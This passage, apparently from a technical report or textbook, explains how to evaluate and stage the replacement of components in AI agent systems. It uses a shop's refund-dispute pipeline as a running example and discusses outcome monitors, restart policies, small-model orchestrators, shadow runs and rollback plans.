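The total gain is 0.11. If the shop changes the response first, the response adds 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08 and the rule adds 0.71 − 0.68 = 0.03. If it changes the rule first, the rule adds only 0.61 − 0.60 = 0.01 and the response adds 0.10. Neither order is the correct one. The 0.02 difference arises because the new rule helps more when reviewers can act on the contradictions it finds.

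When deciding whether to buy the new rule, the shop should use the figure that matches its plans. If it handles 100 disputes a day and each extra success is worth 100 dollars, the rule is worth 300 dollars a day with the new response and 100 dollars a day without it. If the supplier charges 150 dollars a day, buying the rule makes sense only if the shop also changes what reviewers see.

All four figures have to come from the same kind of claims, with the same staff and budget, and each needs a lot of data. With 1,000 disputes under each combination, the margin of error on the difference between 0.68 and 0.71 is about 0.04, so the shop couldn't distinguish the rule's contribution from zero.

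The split is uninformative when the old rule never triggers a response. If the old system never warned anyone, better warning text changes nothing under the old rule, so the entire gain is counted as a rule effect. Valuing a detector requires comparing it with another way of triggering the same response, such as warning every time or at random.

### Three replacements and where their results came from

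In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran comparisons of this kind. They studied faults like the one that turned days into hours, where a tool returns a wrong value in the right format. Their monitor learns regularities from clean runs, for example that a price is always positive or that a returned flight number matches the one requested. When a result breaks one of these regularities, the monitor attaches a note that the agent is free to ignore. The note names the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover.

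The researchers injected faults into 80 workflows and ran four language models on each. With the monitor, the share of completed workflows rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. This is good evidence on question A for workflows that contain such faults. It doesn't show what caused the gain, since the agents without the monitor never received a warning.

Further experiments on other workflows suggest that the useful part of the warning was its list of recovery tools. When agents got a warning after every tool result, they completed 43 of 114 workflows if the warning listed recovery tools and 30 if it didn't. They completed 29 with no warning. In another experiment, agents completed 33 workflows when the warning came with the faulty result and 32 when the researchers delayed it until a later, normal-looking result. That experiment could easily have missed a timing effect smaller than about 18 points.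 The detector also selected which workflows got a warning, so the value of that selection remains untested.

The 5.8-point difference between the package's gain of 17.2 points and the list's gain of 11.4 does not measure the detector's contribution. Zhang and Chang point out that the two gains come from different workflows and warning rules, so they lack the shared middle combination needed to separate the detector's effect from the list's.

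The monitor also has limits. In a customer-service test, it raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks for a fault that usually stopped the agent, but completion stayed at 35 of 50 for a fault the agent usually survived. It detected only about 46 percent of a set of faults that imitated real incidents and were written by someone who hadn't seen its checks, and completion didn't improve. On workflows without faults, five runs succeeded because of the monitor and five failed because of it. A business whose tools rarely fail would therefore gain little and still have to deal with false alarms.

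In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a small model watches a programming agent and stops runs that it predicts will fail. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) kept this model the same and changed how the agent restarts. A "cold" restart begins again from nothing. RestartSmart instead gives the new attempt the code edits from the abandoned one, without its reasoning, and the agent can inspect, apply or discard them.

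On 100 software problems with five runs each, the agent solved 66.6 percent without intervention, 66.8 percent with cold restarts and 71.8 percent with RestartSmart. The published rates imply that the alarm stopped 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

| Response to the same alarms | Failing runs rescued | Successful runs spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
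| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| RestartSmart | 33 | 7 | +26 |

Most of RestartSmart's advantage over cold restarts came from spoiling fewer good runs rather than rescuing more failing ones. An engineer who saw only the cold-restart result might have concluded that the alarm was useless and tried to build a better one. RestartSmart used 43.8 percent more tokens than a single run, while cold restarts used 18.2 percent more. For the two other language models that Wang and colleagues tested, RestartSmart's lead over cold restarts was smaller and could have been chance, although the pooled results of all three models favour it.

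For the shop, this supports the earlier suggestion that whoever takes over a claim should get the evidence without the previous component's conclusion.

A component can also improve by its own measure while making the system worse at its task. *SchemaRouter* (Cho, 2026) describes a router that chooses which databases to query and which fields to fetch so that a language model can answer questions about materials. A setting that fetched as few fields as possible scored 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of fetched fields that were needed with the share of needed fields that were fetched. A setting that fetched more fields scored 0.59 on F1, but it led to a higher share of correct answers (0.71, compared with 0.56), even though both settings chose the same databases.

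For example, suppose a refund decision needs four fields. Fetching only three of them gives an F1 of 0.86, while fetching all four plus three useless ones gives 0.73. The first choice scores higher, but the claim can't be decided if the missing field is the delivery date. F1 penalizes missing and superfluous fields similarly, but the superfluous ones add very little text here. The generous setting raised the retrieved text from 188 tokens to 227.

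Cho tested 110 questions in one run with simulated databases, and the same language model wrote and graded the answers. The exact figures may not hold up, but the mechanism is plausible enough that the shop should check any component score against finished claims.

### Smaller models and trained orchestrators

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, propose replacement on a much larger scale. They object that developers usually send all of an agent's requests to one large general model, even though the requests are comparatively simple. They argue that small models should do this work and outline a method for converting existing applications. They cite a forecast that the market for AI agents would grow from 5.2 billion dollars in late 2024 to nearly 200 billion by 2034, so the sums involved could be large. *Small Language Models for Agentic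 Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as safety-critical judgments and very long documents.

The argument is strongest for requests with a narrow range of answers, such as picking the language of a reply. It is weaker where mistakes are expensive. Suppose the investigating version costs 50 cents a claim with a large model and 5 cents with a small one. At 1,000 claims a day, the small model saves the shop 450 dollars a day. If each mistake costs 100 dollars, five extra mistakes a day wipe out that saving, so the small model is worth using only if its error rate is less than half a percentage point higher than the large model's. The shop would need thousands of claims to detect a difference that small.

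The security-incident experiment showed that keeping a large model in reserve doesn't always help. The small orchestrator that Su and colleagues trained roughly matched much larger models at about 30 percent of the cost, so small size alone is a poor reason to reject a candidate.

An orchestrator that makes the same kind of choice many times can be a good candidate for replacement. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that turns a written request into a formal plan. Specialised agents repair errors in the plan, and an orchestrator picks which agent to run next, until a checking program accepts the result. A large commercial model previously made every choice. The paper replaces it with a small model that runs on a single graphics processor and outputs only the number of the next agent.

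The small model was trained on recorded runs with GPT-5-mini as orchestrator. Only runs that ended in a valid plan were kept, and each choice in them was treated as correct. About 200 accepted runs, reworded in many ways, yielded 12,000 to 15,000 training examples. The new orchestrator succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini and came within three percentage points of the stronger Gemini-3-Flash. Orchestration cost 0.4 cents a task, compared with 18 cents for GPT-5-mini.

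This supports adopting the package, at least for tasks like these. It is harder to tell how much the trained orchestrator contributed, because the researchers also expanded the pool of agents from 13 to 21 and added three fixed rules for obvious choices. Five of the new agents don't use a language model, which could by itself reduce the number of model calls. Isolating the orchestrator's effect requires comparing it with a prompted one that has the same agents and rules. A run that ends well can also contain pointless steps, which the small model would learn to copy. Like the training method of Su and colleagues, this one needs outcomes that a program can check, which refund decisions rarely provide.

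Training an orchestrator may make the next replacement harder. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes trained orchestrators as expensive to adapt when the available models change, because what they have learned about each model is stored in their weights. It proposes a written handbook that different orchestrators can use without retraining. The handbook lists the skills that tasks require, how well each agent performs them and what each agent costs. A weaker orchestrator needs a less detailed version, since it often misjudges which narrow skill a task requires. If the shop kept such a handbook, it could replace the refund component by testing the new one and revising its entry, without changing the orchestrator.

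### Making the change in stages

The shop should first write the contract. The contract covers formats, units and time limits, along with the figures that other parts have come to depend on: 100 escalations a day, 12 wrongful denials, 18 wrongful approvals, and how often claims with a reported error probability of 0.08 turn out wrong. For each figure, the shop sets a range that the new component must stay within.

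If the aim is to save money, the contract should also state how much worse the results may get. Zhang and Chang describe a test of a new rule for when an agent may stop working. The developer decided beforehand that task completion could fall by at most 10 points. The agent completed 97 of 132 tasks with the new rule and 92 with the old one. Cases of stopping too early fell from 40 in 66 to none. Zhang and Chang accept the completion counts as evidence that completion stayed within the limit, but not that it improved. A 10-point limit would allow the shop 100 extra wrong outcomes a day, so the shop needs a much smaller one.

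Next, the shop *replays past cases*. This is quick for a classifier and shows which kinds of claims get a different answer. But old records have the gaps described earlier, especially for a component that works in a loop. Zhang and Chang cite a pilot study in which few recorded states were still valid after researchers switched the model.

In a *shadow run*, the new component receives live claims and the shop records its answers without acting on them. When both components give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so staff need to examine only the disagreements. Suppose there are 50 a day, and staff side with the new component in 30 and the old one in 20. After one day, that split could easily be chance. If it continues for a week, the total is 210 to 140, which is very unlikely to be chance, and the new component is better by about one claim in 100. But a shadow run can't show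 how customers react, and the investigating version couldn't get past its first question to a customer.

The shop can then *release the component to a small share* of customers, perhaps 5 percent. It should assign customers at random and keep each one with the same component, so that nobody can resubmit a claim in the hope of reaching the more lenient one. With the old component, about 3.2 percent of all claims end in a wrong decision, including reviewers' mistakes. At 50 claims a day, the margin of error on the difference between the two components' error rates takes about 25 days to shrink to one percentage point, assuming staff learn the right answer to every claim immediately. Frauds that take 90 days to discover will delay the result further.

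A small release can also hide problems of scale. If a new component escalates twice as often, it adds five reviews a day when it handles 5 percent of claims, too few to notice, but 100 when it handles all of them. Before expanding the release, the shop should multiply the new escalation rate by the full number of claims and test how reviewers cope with a queue of that length.

At each step, the shop should compare results for the whole task: right and wrong outcomes, appeals, waiting times and total cost, including retries and reviewers' time. If it also changes the case files or the refusal letters, it should do so in a separate step or test all four combinations of old and new.

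Throughout, the shop has to *be able to switch back*. It should keep the old component ready to run, along with the threshold that staff set for it. It should decide in advance what will trigger a return, for example more than 20 wrongful denials a day in the audits. Claims already in progress should finish with the component that started them. If the new component stores notes in a format that the old one can't read, the shop can't switch back, even though the old program still runs.

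### When the new part needs a new verdict

Some replacements don't change whether a component counts as an agent. If a new classifier reads the same four fields, was trained with the same objective and doesn't change after deployment, the shop has to check the classifier's contract but can keep calling the component a capability.

A change in how the component gets its behaviour does reopen the question, even if the interface stays the same. Examples are switching from the frozen version to the learning one and changing the training objective. One supplier may train a classifier to match the decisions of careful staff, while another trains one to save money. Both classifiers return the same three words and may agree on nearly all of last year's claims. The shop should ask for the training objective and repeat the earlier test with a shorter appeal period.

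Replacing the classifier with the investigating version reopens a different question, because the new component chooses its own steps. A new response policy can also reopen that question, even if the component stays the same. If the shop starts sending the investigating version a list of recovery tools with each warning, the component has more options than it had during its tests.

A replacement can also reduce how much a component decides while it runs. The small orchestrator that Mangannavar and colleagues trained can only choose one of 21 agents, and how it chooses is fixed once training ends. By Foster's test, it is probably closer to executing a policy than the prompted model it replaced was.

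The shop can keep this check short by adding three entries to the contract: who trains the component and how often, what the training rewards, and which steps the component may choose itself. If any entry differs for the new component, the shop should repeat the relevant tests of agency before the small release, while the component's answers don't yet affect anyone.
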